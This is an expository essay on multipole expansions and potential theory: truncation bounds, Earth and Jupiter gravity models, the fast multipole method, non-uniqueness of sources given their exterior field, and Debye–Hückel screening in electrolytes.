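The series works only outside the sphere of radius $a$ and fails even at empty points inside it. On the midplane at $r = a/2$, the true potential is 0.894, but the successive sums are 2, −2, 10 and −30, and they keep growing in magnitude. An observer close to the waist of a long, thin source would need a different description, although Laplace's equation holds there too.

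### Fewer numbers farther away

To make $(a/r)^{p+1}$ no larger than some small number $\varepsilon$, the observer needs

$$p + 1 \geq \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/a)}.$$

The table gives the result when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million.

| Distance | Highest degree needed | Number of moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1a | 144 | 21,025 |
| 2a | 19 | 400 |
| 10a | 5 | 36 |
| 100a | 2 | 9 |
| 1,000a | 1 | 4 |
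| 1,000,000a | 0 | 1 |

The decline is steep near the source and slow farther out. Between $1.1a$ and $10a$ the list shrinks from thousands of numbers to a few dozen, but getting from four numbers to one takes another factor of a thousand in distance. At $10a$, improving the accuracy from one part in a million to one part in $10^{12}$ only raises the number of moments needed from 36 to 144.

The errors here are fractions of $A/r$, the potential the source would have if all its charge had the same sign. Strictly, the bound also contains a factor $r/(r-a)$, which is 1.1 at $10a$ and 11 at $1.1a$. For a mass, $A/r$ is the leading term. For a neutral body, the true potential is much smaller than $A/r$, so the same percentage accuracy requires more moments. If the dipole is about as large as $Aa$, one more degree is enough.

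The counts are enough for any source of the given size, but a particular source may need fewer numbers. For example, eight numbers, a charge and three coordinates for each of the two charges above, give their field exactly at every distance. The moments are more useful when the source has many more parts, or when the observer doesn't know what the parts are.

Two observers with instruments of different quality would keep lists of different lengths, which seemed awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The multipole expansion makes this less serious because, if both observers use the same origin, the shorter list is the beginning of the longer one.

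### The choice of origin

Observers may not use the same origin, however, and most of the moments depend on it. If the origin moves by $\mathbf{d}$, every position $\mathbf{x}'$ becomes $\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{d}$, and the dipole changes to

$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{p} - Q\mathbf{d}.$$

If $Q$ is not zero, choosing $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{p}/Q$ makes the dipole vanish. For a mass distribution, $\mathbf{p}/M$ is the average position of the mass, or centre of mass, so the dipole about that point is always zero. An astronomer who describes a star by its mass and the position of its centre still uses four numbers, as in the table at $1{,}000a$, but three of them are now coordinates.

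If $Q$ is zero, the dipole is the same about every origin, so moving the origin cannot remove it. Fowler's *Electric Multipoles* explains that a neutral body has a dipole whenever the average position of its positive charge differs from that of its negative charge. Water molecules, for example, have a large dipole, which is why water weakens electric fields so strongly.

The two-charge example lies between these cases. Its total charge is $q$ and its dipole is $3qa$, so the dipole vanishes about the point $z = 3a$, which is outside the source. This cannot happen with masses, because they are all positive, so their weighted average position always lies among them. If the charge $+2q$ shrank towards $+q$, the total charge would approach zero and the point where the dipole vanishes would move to infinity.

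Moving the origin to $z = 3a$ removes the dipole, which makes the one-term approximation more accurate but can make longer ones less accurate. At the point on the positive axis $100a$ from the old origin, the total charge alone gives the potential to within 0.08% instead of 2.9%. But the charges now lie up to $4a$ from the origin, so the later terms shrink more slowly. At the point $10a$ from the old origin, the error after degree 3 is 0.008, about 600 times larger than before.

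The moments about one origin still determine those about another. A new moment of degree $l$ depends only on the old moments of degree $l$ and lower, so an observer who knows every moment up to degree $p$ can convert them exactly to a new origin. *A Fast Algorithm for Particle Simulations* (Greengard and Rokhlin, 1987) shows this for charges in a plane. Observers who use different origins but stop at the same degree therefore have the same information about the source. They may still predict slightly different fields, because each assumes that the unknown higher moments about their own origin are zero.

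### The Earth's gravity field

Geodesists put the origin at the Earth's centre of mass, so the Earth's potential has no dipole term. The largest correction comes from the bulge at the equator:

$$V = -\frac{GM}{r}\left[1 - J_2\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2 P_2(\sin\phi) + \dots\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the latitude and $R$ is the equatorial radius, 6,378 kilometres. The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) publishes standard values for the coefficients. The figure in IERS's *Geopotential* (2018) corresponds to $J_2 = 1.0826 \times 10^{-3}$. The other coefficients are of order $10^{-6}$ or smaller, according to *Guidelines for use*, part of a European engineering standard for spacecraft.

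IERS also recommends how many degrees to keep for satellites at different distances for the calculated orbit to be accurate to within half a millimetre. The table lists these recommendations with the maximum size of the oblateness term, as a fraction of $GM/r$.

| Orbit | Distance from Earth's centre (km) | Oblateness term | Recommended degree | Number of moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlette | 7,331 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 | 8,281 |
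| Lageos | 12,270 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 441 |
| GPS | 26,600 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 169 |
| Moon | 384,400 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | | |

Observatories use lasers to track Starlette and Lageos, which are dense spheres covered with reflectors. At the Moon's distance, the worst-case bound requires 16 moments for an accuracy of one in a million, but the Earth's mass and the position of its centre are enough to give better accuracy than that. They are enough because the Earth is nearly a sphere, while the bound allows for any arrangement of mass inside the radius $a$.

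As with Mercury's orbit around the Sun, the effect of even a small term accumulates. For a circular orbit tilted at an angle $I$ to the equator, the formula in *Effect of terrestrial oblateness on artificial satellite orbits* reduces to

$$\dot{\Omega} = -\frac{3}{2}J_2\,\omega\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2\cos I,$$

where $\omega$ is the satellite's angular speed and $\dot\Omega$ is the rate at which the plane of the orbit turns about the Earth's axis. At Starlette's distance and a tilt of 50 degrees, the plane turns by about 3.9 degrees a day and comes full circle in three months. If the Earth were a point mass, the plane would stay fixed. For the Moon, the same formula gives only about 7 arcseconds a year, compared with the 19 degrees or so a year that the Sun's pull causes. Modern calculations of the Moon's motion nevertheless include terms for the Earth's shape up to degree five.

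The number of terms an observer needs therefore depends on how far ahead they want to predict, as well as on the distance. *Guidelines for use* gives a procedure for choosing the maximum degree. It starts from the geodesist William Kaula's rule of thumb that the Earth's coefficients shrink roughly as $10^{-5}/l^2$, where $l$ is the degree, and then accounts for how each term weakens with distance. At about four Earth radii, the terms of degree 8 are smaller than the errors in a model that runs to degree 360. But the standard makes an exception for satellites that repeatedly pass over the same points on the ground, because a tiny term can push such a satellite the same way each time until the effect becomes significant.

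Describing Earth's gravitational field close to the ground takes millions of moments. EGM2008, the model IERS recommends, is complete to degree 2159, or about 4.7 million moments. The largest model in the catalogue of the International Centre for Global Earth Models (ICGEM), from 2026, reaches degree 11,000, or about 121 million moments. Its finest details are less than two kilometres across.

Satellites alone cannot provide this detail. A 2025 model in the same catalogue that uses only satellite data stops at degree 300. At a height of 250 kilometres, the degree-300 part of the potential is about 100,000 times weaker than at the ground, and the degree-11,000 part is more than $10^{180}$ times weaker. The 2026 model therefore also uses gravity measurements at the surface, radar measurements of the sea's height and maps of the terrain.

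### Using the bound to speed up calculations

Programmers rely on the same bound when they simulate large numbers of charges or stars. Every particle acts on every other, so a direct calculation for $N$ particles takes about $N^2$ steps. To avoid this, Andrew Appel replaced each distant cluster with a point mass at its centre. Greengard and Rokhlin note that his method is less efficient when the user wants high precision and the particles are spread fairly evenly. Their later algorithm, the fast multipole method, keeps as many moments as the chosen precision requires, and its running time grows in proportion to $N$.

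The algorithm divides the region into four square boxes, each of those into four more, and so on, until the smallest boxes hold only a few particles. It calculates the moments of each smallest box, then shifts them to the centre of the next larger box and adds them together, which works because potentials add. For each receiving box, it converts the moments of distant boxes into a power series for the potential near the receiving box's centre. It uses the largest boxes that are far enough away, so each box receives contributions from at most 27 others at each level. It calculates interactions between individual particles only if they are in the same or neighbouring smallest boxes.

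"Far enough away" comes from the truncation bound. Greengard and Rokhlin treat charges in a plane, where the potential depends on the logarithm of distance. If $c$ is the observer's distance divided by the radius of the cluster, the error after $p$ terms is at most

$$\frac{A}{c-1}\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^p.$$

The three-dimensional bound is the same expression divided by $r$, and the proof again uses a geometric series. The algorithm uses moments only when $c$ is at least 2, so each further term at least halves the error bound. The number of terms needed depends on the required precision, not on the number of particles in the cluster. In a plane, each degree after the first adds two numbers, so 20 terms need about 40 numbers. In three dimensions, the same separation requires about 400 numbers for an accuracy of one in a million, as in the row for $2a$ above.

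In their tests, Greengard and Rokhlin used 20 terms, enough for about five correct digits, and the measured errors were about as large as the bounds predict. For 1,600 particles, the method was roughly 40 times faster than direct calculation. For 12,800 particles, it took about a minute on a 1980s VAX computer, and they estimated that direct calculation would have taken about five hours.

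## What does the outside field leave unknown about the source?

A solid ball and a thin hollow shell with the same mass $M$, outer radius $a$ and centre have the same gravitational field outside, so an observer cannot distinguish them by measuring that field. Rolling them down a slope would distinguish them, because the shell has a larger moment of inertia ($\tfrac{2}{3}Ma^2$ against $\tfrac{2}{5}Ma^2$) and arrives later. Different irregular bodies can also share the same outside field, and mathematicians can say precisely which sources do.

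### Which sources look alike from outside

Take two sources inside a ball of radius $a$, and let $\sigma$ be the difference between their densities. Their exterior potentials are equal if and only if

$$\int \sigma\,h\;d^3x = 0$$

for every function $h$ that is harmonic throughout the ball and slightly beyond it.

One half of the proof uses the function $1/|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the observer's position outside the ball. This function is harmonic in $\mathbf{x}'$ except at $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}$, so it is one of the allowed functions $h$. With this $h$, the condition means that the two potentials are equal at $\mathbf{x}$.

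For the other half, suppose that the potentials agree outside the ball, and let $w$ be their difference. Then $w$ is zero outside, and $\nabla^2 w = -4\pi k\sigma$. Green's identity, applied to a slightly larger ball, gives

$$\int \left(h\,\nabla^2 w - w\,\nabla^2 h\right)d^3x = \oint\left(h\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial n} - w\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial n}\right)dS.$$

The right-hand side is zero because $w$ and its gradient vanish on the surface. The second term on the left is zero because $h$ is harmonic. This leaves $-4\pi k\int h\sigma\,d^3x = 0$.

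The simplest harmonic functions are 1, $x$, $y$ and $z$, which give the total charge and the dipole. Functions such as $xy$ and $x^2-y^2$ come next and give the quadrupole. The function $r^2$ is not harmonic, because its Laplacian is 6 rather than zero. Its average over the mass determines the moment of inertia of a ball or a shell, so the outside field leaves that moment unknown.

### Sources with no field outside

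Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă (2010) prove in *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem* that the densities with no exterior field are exactly the Laplacians of functions that vanish outside the ball. If $\chi$ is such a function and $\sigma = \nabla^2\chi$, then $-4\pi k\chi$ satisfies the field equation for $\sigma$ and is zero far away, so it must be the potential, and it is zero everywhere outside the ball because $\chi$ is. Conversely, if a density has no exterior potential, dividing its potential by $-4\pi k$ gives a suitable $\chi$. Adding $\nabla^2\chi$ to any source therefore leaves the field outside the ball unchanged.

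Such densities need not look like shells. Choosing $\chi = z(a^2-r^2)^3$ inside the ball gives

$$\sigma = 6z\,(a^2-r^2)(9r^2-5a^2).$$

In the upper half of the ball, this charge is negative out to about $0.745a$ and positive beyond that. In the lower half the signs are reversed. The field outside is zero in every direction. (Some oscillating sources likewise emit no waves.)

No ordinary mass can be such a source by itself. But if a planet's density is positive throughout, adding a small enough multiple of $\sigma$ keeps it positive and does not change the exterior field. As Yurtsever and colleagues point out, knowing that density is positive is not enough to determine the source uniquely.

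### The smallest lossless summary

The multipole moments are integrals of the density against harmonic functions, and combinations of those functions approximate any other allowed $h$ arbitrarily closely, so two sources with the same moments have the same exterior field. An observer can calculate all the moments from the exterior field, so any summary that determines the field must determine the moments too. The full list of moments is therefore the smallest lossless summary for observers outside the ball. The list is still infinite, because any single moment can change while the others stay the same.

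The exterior field still leaves out most of the source. A density has $(p+1)(p+2)(p+3)/6$ independent integrals against products of powers of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to total degree $p$, but the exterior field determines only $(p+1)^2$ combinations of them. That is 121 out of 286 for degree 10, and 10,201 out of 176,851 for degree 100. The potential on one enclosing sphere determines the rest of the exterior field, so the field reduces a density that varies in three dimensions to a function on a surface.

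George Green's equivalent layer turns that function into an actual source. To replace a charge $q$ at a point $\mathbf{x}'$ inside the sphere, spread it over the surface with density

$$s(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{q}{4\pi a}\,\frac{a^2-r'^2}{|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{x}'|^3},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a point on the sphere. The total is still $q$, and the field outside stays the same. For a charge at $0.9a$, the layer is 190 times denser than average at the nearest point and 0.028 times the average at the farthest. Any other source becomes a sum of such layers.

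The layer is unique once the sphere is chosen. Costin, Costin and colleagues (2026), in *On the properties of the potential and the spherical harmonic expansions*, derive a formula for recovering it from the exterior field of any solid body with bounded density. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{2\pi k}\left(E_r - \frac{V}{2a}\right),$$

where $E_r$ is the outward field and $V$ the potential just outside the sphere. For a point charge $Q$ at the centre, the formula gives $Q/4\pi a^2$, an even layer, as it should. The layer for a mass is never negative, so gravity measurements alone cannot rule out that a planet is hollow, with all its mass on an enclosing sphere.

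### What a small patch of perfect data would reveal

In principle, an observer can find a source's moments from the potential in one small region of empty space outside it. The potential in empty space is harmonic, so near any point it equals its Taylor series. If two potentials agree throughout a small region, all derivatives of their difference are zero there, so its Taylor series is zero and the difference vanishes in a ball that extends beyond the region. Repeating the argument from ball to ball shows that the potentials agree at every point connected to the region by empty space. This property is called unique continuation.

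Yurtsever and colleagues prove a version that needs data only on a surface. If two exterior potentials agree on any open patch of an enclosing sphere, however small, they agree on the whole sphere. A perfect map of the field above one city would therefore determine every moment of the Earth, including its total mass, which Gauss's law gives from the field over a full enclosing surface.

Real maps have errors, so an observer who maps only a patch of a sphere can miss some fields. For example, one pattern of degree $l$ varies as $\sin^l\theta\cos l\varphi$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the north pole and $\varphi$ is the longitude. It is strongest around the equator, and within 30 degrees of the pole its strength is at most $1/2^l$ of its maximum. For degree 100, that is less than one part in $10^{30}$, so an observer confined to the polar region would need measurements accurate to 30 digits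 to detect the pattern.

### Extrapolating inward

Satellites can cover nearly the whole globe, but they have to measure from above. To carry the degree-$l$ part of the potential down from the satellite's distance $r$ to the Earth's radius $R$, analysts have to multiply it by

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{l+1}.$$

Calculating the field closer to the source multiplies the measurement errors at each degree by the same factor as the field itself. For a satellite 500 kilometres above Earth, $r/R$, its distance from Earth's centre divided by Earth's radius, is about 6,871/6,371. The factor is then about 2,060 at degree 100, which corresponds to features about 200 kilometres across. It is about 4 million at degree 200 and about 7.5 billion at degree 300. Predicting the field farther away is easy because it divides the errors by the same factors.

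*High-dimensional experiments for the downward continuation using the LRFMP algorithm* (2023) classifies downward continuation as an exponentially ill-posed problem. The data determine the surface field uniquely, but tiny errors in the data can produce enormous errors in the computed field. Analysts control these errors by adding assumptions, for example that the surface field is fairly smooth, so the result depends on those assumptions as well as the data.

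Even with a perfect list of moments, finding the field in a valley can be difficult. A valley can lie below the smallest sphere that encloses the planet, where the multipole series usually fails to converge. Costin and colleagues show that it would converge there only if the gravity of the planet's highest peak matched that of the rest of the planet in a precise way, which they do not expect of any real solid body. The moments still determine the field in the valley by unique continuation, but summing the series is not a way to find it.

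### What restores uniqueness

Observers can recover more of the source if they already know something about it. In 1938, P. Novikov proved that the exterior field determines the shape of a body of known uniform density if the candidate shapes are all star-shaped about a common point. A body is star-shaped about a point if every straight line from that point to any part of the body stays inside the body.

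The theorem has a short proof. Suppose two such bodies, $D_1$ and $D_2$, have the same density and exterior field, and put the origin at the common point. Every function that is harmonic on the combined body has the same integral over both. If $h$ is harmonic, so is $3h + \mathbf{x}\cdot\nabla h$, which is the divergence of $h\mathbf{x}$. Integrating it over each body and applying the divergence theorem gives

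$$\oint_{\partial D_1} h\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dS = \oint_{\partial D_2} h\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}\,dS,$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is the outward normal. Because the bodies are star-shaped, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}$ is never negative.

The masses are equal, so if the bodies differ, part of $D_1$ sticks out of $D_2$. Choose the harmonic function that equals 1 on the exposed surface of $D_1$ and 0 on the exposed surface of $D_2$. It lies between 0 and 1 inside. Let $A$ be the integral of $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}$ over the exposed surface of $D_1$, and $B$ its integral over the part of $D_2$'s surface buried inside $D_1$. The left-hand side above is at least $A$, and the right-hand side is at most $B$. But $A - B$ is three times the volume of the part of $D_1$ that sticks out, so $A$ is larger than $B$ and the two sides cannot be equal.

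*Inverse problem of potential theory* (Ramm, 2018) cites a 1990 extension by A. Margulis to bodies that are star-shaped about different points. It also claims to prove the theorem for bodies that are not star-shaped at all, but this cannot be right. A uniform ball of radius 1 and a shell of the same material between radii 1 and 1.26 have the same volume, so their fields are identical outside the shell. On the shell's inner surface the outward normal points towards the centre, so $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{n}$ is negative there and the proof above fails.

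The exterior field also determines the density if the observer knows which region the source fills and knows that the density is harmonic there, a case listed in *Computational identification of the source domain in an inverse problem* (2025). Two candidates with the same exterior field differ by a density $\sigma$ that integrates to zero against every harmonic function. Here $\sigma$ is itself harmonic, so $\int\sigma^2\,d^3x = 0$ and the candidates are the same. If imaging has located several separate source regions, the exterior field determines how much of it comes from each, according to *A uniqueness theorem in potential theory with implications for tomography-assisted inversion* (2017). It does not determine how the source is arranged within a region.

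Yurtsever and colleagues prove that at most one finite set of point masses can produce a given exterior field. If two different sets did, subtracting one from the other would leave some point masses, positive or negative, with no field outside. By unique continuation, the field would then be zero right up to each remaining point, which is impossible because the potential near a point mass grows without limit. If atoms were classical points, a perfect record of a rock's exterior field would therefore determine the position of every atom, but with any instrument noise, a huge number of arrangements would fit equally well.

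### Jupiter's core

For Jupiter, most of the prior knowledge comes from physics. The planet is fluid, so pressure must balance gravity and rotation at every depth. If scientists also know the equation of state, which relates density to pressure, temperature and composition, they can calculate the shape of each layer. Apart from the winds, the main unknown is then how density varies with depth, which is a function of one variable instead of three.

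Scientists measure Jupiter's gravity by tracking the motion of NASA's Juno spacecraft, which has orbited the planet since 2016. *Study of Jupiter's Interior* (Militzer and Hubbard, 2024) compares the resulting gravity coefficients, given in millionths, with those from earlier missions.

| Coefficient | Before Juno | Juno |
|---|---|---|
| J₂ | 14,697 ± 1 | 14,696.5735 ± 0.0017 |
| J₄ | −584 ± 5 | −586.6085 ± 0.0024 |
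| J₆ | 31 ± 20 | 34.2007 ± 0.0067 |

They fitted their models to coefficients up to degree 10. The odd-degree coefficients would be zero if Jupiter rotated as a single body, because its northern and southern halves would then match. *Quantification of Tides in Giant Planets from Observations* (2026) reports that Juno detected these odd coefficients for the first time, up to degree 9. They come from Jupiter's winds, which appear to reach a depth of about 3,000 kilometres.

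The traditional model of Jupiter had a dense core of heavy elements (anything heavier than helium) beneath two layers of hydrogen and helium. According to *Formation of Giant Planets* (2025), the measured $J_4$ and $J_6$ are smaller in magnitude than such models predicted. Militzer and Hubbard tried models with two to six layers. Their two-layer models missed $J_4$ by about 0.3 millionths, more than 100 times the measurement uncertainty. Three-layer models could fit, but only if the composition changed at about 5 million atmospheres, whereas simulations of hydrogen and helium put that change near 1 million.

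The models they prefer have a dilute core, a large central region made of about 18% heavy elements by mass and the rest hydrogen and helium. A compact core can sit inside it, but only one of at most about 3 Earth masses, less than 1% of Jupiter's mass. This limit depends on the equation of state. If hydrogen and helium were 2 or 3% less dense at certain pressures than simulations indicate, a core of 5 or 6 Earth masses would fit. Helled, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Revelations on Jupiter's Formation, Evolution and Interior*, consider errors of a few per cent plausible, because no experiment has reproduced the most relevant conditions inside the planet.

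Several models still fit because the coefficients depend mostly on the outer part of the planet. The moment of degree $l$ weights mass by $r^l$, so material near the centre contributes little. Militzer and Hubbard calculate that the contributions to $J_2$, $J_4$, $J_6$ and $J_8$ peak at 68, 83, 88 and 91% of Jupiter's radius. They also construct a density change that alters $J_4$ but, to a first approximation, leaves the mass and $J_2$ the same. A more complicated change could leave all ten measured coefficients the same, since ten conditions cannot determine a whole density curve.

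Even a known density would not determine the composition. Helled and colleagues give an example in which an extra 10 Earth masses of heavy elements near the centre would go unnoticed if the temperature there were 40,000 kelvin instead of 20,000. They conclude that the gravity data allow a small compact core but do not require one.

Recent work has not settled how far Jupiter's core extends. *The shape of Jupiter is redefined by radio-occultation data* (Galanti and Kaspi, 2026) reports that Jupiter's radius is 4 kilometres smaller at the equator and 12 kilometres smaller at the poles than scientists had thought. The new shape slightly raises the estimated average density but leaves the extent of the dilute core unchanged. *Jupiter's Evolving Interior as a Source of Episodic Heating on Europa* (2026) still considers both compact and extended cores. It notes that independent groups derived extended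 cores from the same Juno data, but that models of Jupiter's history do not easily explain why such a core would not have mixed with the layers above it by now.

These groups agree on $J_4$ to a few parts in a million but disagree about what lies at the centre. If outside observers are bound to share a summary of Jupiter, it is the list of moments rather than a picture of the interior. Waves inside the planet may eventually help to choose between the models. They could explain signs in Juno's tracking data that the gravity field changes over time, and the frequencies of some of them depend on how thick and how deep the layers around the core are.

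## What remains of a charge's field in matter whose charges can move?

Salt dissolved in water separates into sodium ions with charge $+e$ and chloride ions with charge $-e$, which move freely. If someone fixes an extra positive charge in the solution, chloride ions gather around it and sodium ions move away. The field of the rearranged ions opposes the field of the added charge, and beyond a few nanometres the two nearly cancel. Peter Debye and Erich Hückel calculated in 1923 how quickly the field in such a solution weakens with distance. This screening also happens in metals and in plasmas (gases hot enough for electrons to separate from their atoms).

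### The Debye–Hückel calculation

A charge $q$ is fixed at the origin. Far from the charge, the solution contains $n_i$ ions of kind $i$ per unit volume, each with charge $q_i$, and is neutral overall, so $\sum_i q_i n_i = 0$. The water molecules weaken every electric field by a factor $\varepsilon$ of about 80, the dielectric constant, so $k/\varepsilon$ replaces $k$ in Coulomb's law.

An ion has energy $q_iV$ where the potential is $V$. In thermal equilibrium at temperature $T$, Boltzmann's law gives the density of ions as

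$$n_i(r) = n_i\,e^{-q_iV(r)/k_BT},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, sodium ions are 2.7 times rarer where the potential is 26 millivolts higher.

The ions also produce a field, so their charge belongs in the equation for the potential. Away from the origin, this gives the Poisson–Boltzmann equation:

$$\nabla^2V = -\frac{4\pi k}{\varepsilon}\sum_i q_i n_i\,e^{-q_iV/k_BT}.$$

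It is hard to solve because $V$ is inside the exponential. If $q_iV$ is much smaller than $k_BT$, however, each exponential is close to $1 - q_iV/k_BT$. The ones contribute nothing, because the solution is neutral, and what remains is linear:

$$\nabla^2V = \frac{V}{\lambda^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda^2} = \frac{4\pi k}{\varepsilon k_BT}\sum_i n_iq_i^2.$$

To solve this, write $V = u(r)/r$, which turns the equation into $u'' = u/\lambda^2$. The solutions are $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and $e^{r/\lambda}$, and the second is impossible because it grows without limit. Very close to the origin, the potential must be that of the charge $q$ alone, so

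$$V(r) = \frac{kq}{\varepsilon r}\,e^{-r/\lambda}.$$

The distance $\lambda$ is the Debye length. For a salt with $n$ ions of each sign per unit volume and charges $\pm e$, it is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon k_BT}{8\pi k\,n e^2}}.$$

Adding salt shortens the screening length, because more ions can rearrange. At a fixed dielectric constant, heating lengthens it, because thermal motion keeps the ions more evenly mixed. The first row of the table uses the conditions from a worked example in Alastuey's *Quantum Coulomb systems* (2010).

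| Medium | Charges of each sign per cubic metre | Temperature (K) | Debye length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water, 0.1 moles per litre | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 300 | 0.97 nanometres |
| Salt water, 0.001 moles per litre | 6.0 × 10²³ | 300 | 9.7 nanometres |
| Plasma similar to the solar wind near the Earth | 10⁷ | 100,000 | 5 metres |

At 20 nanometres from a charge in the stronger solution, the field is nearly 40 million times weaker than in water without ions.

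A massive photon would produce a potential of the same form, with $1/\mu$ in place of $\lambda$, but the exponential decay would occur even in empty space and Gauss's law would fail. In salt water, the ions cause the decay and Gauss's law still holds.

### The charge of the surrounding cloud

The linear equation also gives the charge density of the ions around $q$:

$$\rho_{\text{cloud}}(r) = -\frac{\varepsilon V}{4\pi k\lambda^2} = -\frac{q}{4\pi\lambda^2}\,\frac{e^{-r/\lambda}}{r}.$$

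Adding it up over spherical shells gives the total charge of the cloud:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho_{\text{cloud}}\,4\pi r^2\,dr = -\frac{q}{\lambda^2}\int_0^\infty r\,e^{-r/\lambda}\,dr = -q,$$

because the last integral equals $\lambda^2$. Half of the cloud's charge lies within $1.7\lambda$ of the centre. The original charge and the part of the cloud inside a sphere of radius $r$ add up to $q(1+r/\lambda)e^{-r/\lambda}$, which has the same form as the flux for a massive photon. At five Debye lengths, 4% of $q$ remains.

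The cloud's total charge does not depend on the approximations. If the field falls off faster than $1/r^2$, the flux through a large sphere tends to zero as the sphere grows, and by Gauss's law so must the charge inside. Any theory in which the field decays exponentially therefore gives the cloud a charge of exactly $-q$. The approximation fails close to the central charge, where $q_iV$ is no longer small and the formula wrongly makes the cloud infinitely dense. Alastuey notes that this does not affect the total.

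The cloud is also an average over many arrangements of the ions, and an observer finds the smooth, screened field only by taking that average. In the stronger solution, a sphere one Debye length in radius contains only about half an ion on average. As Brydges and Martin (1998) point out in *Coulomb systems at low density*, no single arrangement of point ions can be spherically symmetric.

### Where the displaced charge goes

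Charge is conserved, so the rearrangement cannot remove $q$. Suppose someone puts a small bead with charge $q$ into neutral salt water in a sealed round flask 10 centimetres across. Ions with total charge $-q$ gather around the bead. This leaves the rest of the solution with charge $+q$, which moves to the outer surface of the liquid and forms a layer about one Debye length thick. Brydges and Martin describe this as a general property of systems with mobile charges, which stay neutral inside by expelling any excess charge to the boundary.

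Both flux measurements agree with Gauss's law. A surface in the liquid, well away from the bead, encloses the bead and its cloud and has almost no flux through it. A surface around the whole flask also encloses the layer, and the flux through it corresponds to $q$.

Because the bead's field does not reach the edge of the liquid, the excess charge spreads evenly over the round surface, wherever the bead is. Moving the bead towards the glass therefore leaves the field outside unchanged, whereas in an empty flask it would strengthen the field on that side. The total charge summarises the field outside almost perfectly, but does not reveal where the bead is. An observer in the liquid, even a micrometre from the bead, cannot find the charge or its position from the average field. If a wire connected the liquid to the ground, the excess charge would flow away and the field outside would vanish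 too.

### Conductors and insulators

In an insulator, the charges cannot leave their molecules. A field can only turn the molecules or pull their positive and negative charges slightly apart. Around a positive charge $q$, their negative ends point inwards, and a charge of

$$-q\left(1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

builds up right next to it. In pure water this is about 99% of $q$, so the field is 80 times weaker than in a vacuum. It still falls off as $1/r^2$, and an observer who knows $\varepsilon$ can work out $q$ from any distance.

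An ion's energy depends on the potential, while a neutral molecule's energy depends only on the field, so raising the potential by the same amount everywhere has no effect on the molecule. The charge that builds up in an insulator is therefore proportional to $\nabla^2V$, which only changes the coefficient in the equation for the potential. In a conductor, the charge is proportional to $V$ itself, which adds the term $V/\lambda^2$ and makes the potential decay exponentially.

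Brydges and Martin review a theorem that a classical gas of dipoles does not screen a charge exponentially at any temperature or density. The theorem is for a model that smooths out the force between dipoles at very short distances. A classical gas of dipoles does screen once it also contains free charges. Even pure water contains free charges, because a few of its molecules split into ions, giving about $10^{-7}$ moles per litre of each sign. Its Debye length is about a micrometre, so it acts as an insulator for an observer 10 nanometres from a charge and as a conductor for one a millimetre away.

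### Sum rules for the cloud

Debye and Hückel assumed that each ion responds to the average potential, that the response is linear and that the ions have no size. In 1968, Frank Stillinger and Ronald Lovett found two rules that do not depend on any of these assumptions. They concern the charge correlation $S(r)$, which is the average product of the charge densities at two points a distance $r$ apart. For a plasma,

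$$\int S\,d^3r = 0, \qquad \int r^2 S\,d^3r = -\frac{3k_BT}{2\pi k}.$$

The first integral includes the correlation of each particle with itself. *Two-dimensional Coulomb systems on a surface of constant negative curvature* attributes the first rule to internal screening, in which a cloud forms around each of the system's own particles and cancels its charge. It attributes the second to external screening, in which the system cancels a very small charge added to it.

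The second rule follows from a short calculation. Add a weak external charge density that varies as a wave of wavelength $2\pi/w$. For each unit of this charge, the plasma responds with a charge of

$$-\frac{4\pi k}{k_BT\,w^2}\,\tilde S(w), \qquad \tilde S(w) = \int S\,d^3r - \frac{w^2}{6}\int r^2S\,d^3r + \dots$$

If the plasma completely cancels very long waves, the response must tend to $-1$ as $w$ tends to zero. That requires $\tilde S(w)$ to approach $k_BT\,w^2/4\pi k$, and matching the terms gives both rules. The second integral depends only on the temperature and the strength of the electric force, so it is the same whatever the size, mass or density of the particles. According to *Finite field formalism for bulk electrolyte solutions* (2020), the rules reflect that the total field inside a conducting medium averages to zero in equilibrium. *Fourth moment sum rule for the charge correlations*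 (2016) notes that such rules are also useful for checking approximate theories.

The fluid must conduct, and its correlations must fall off quickly enough. *The moment sum-rules for ionic liquids at criticality* (Fantoni, 2017) discusses a case in which the second rule fails. Das, Kim and Fisher simulated a fluid of equally sized positive and negative ions and found that the second rule held except at the critical point, the temperature and density at which the liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Earlier theory had not predicted this failure.

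The cloud can cancel more than the total charge. In 1982, Blum, Gruber, Lebowitz and Martin showed that in a conducting phase it cancels every multipole moment of the charges it surrounds, and Martin reviewed this and related rules in 1988. As Brydges and Martin write it, if $c$ is the average charge density of some fixed charges together with their cloud, then

$$\int h\,c\;d^3r = 0$$

for every harmonic polynomial $h$. This is the condition for a source to have no exterior field, so a fixed charge and its cloud are a physical example of the invisible sources constructed earlier.

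A dipole in salt water shows why such a result is plausible. If the dipole and its cloud had a net dipole moment, their potential would fall only as $1/r^2$. It would attract and repel distant ions, and the disturbance in their density would fall off just as slowly. That contradicts the assumption that correlations between the ions fall off quickly. For moments of higher degree, $h$ grows faster with distance, so the correlations have to fall off faster for the integral to converge. The rule for the total charge needs much weaker assumptions, and physicists expect it to hold in quantum systems too.

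### When exponential screening is a theorem

The sum rules determine the cloud's moments but not how quickly the field decays. In 1980, David Brydges and Paul Federbush proved that correlations in a classical system of charges decay exponentially, over a distance close to the Debye length. Brydges and Martin state the conditions for two kinds of ion with hard cores and charges in a rational ratio. The ions must be far enough apart for their cores to matter little, a volume $\lambda^3$ must contain many of them, and the container's walls must be grounded.

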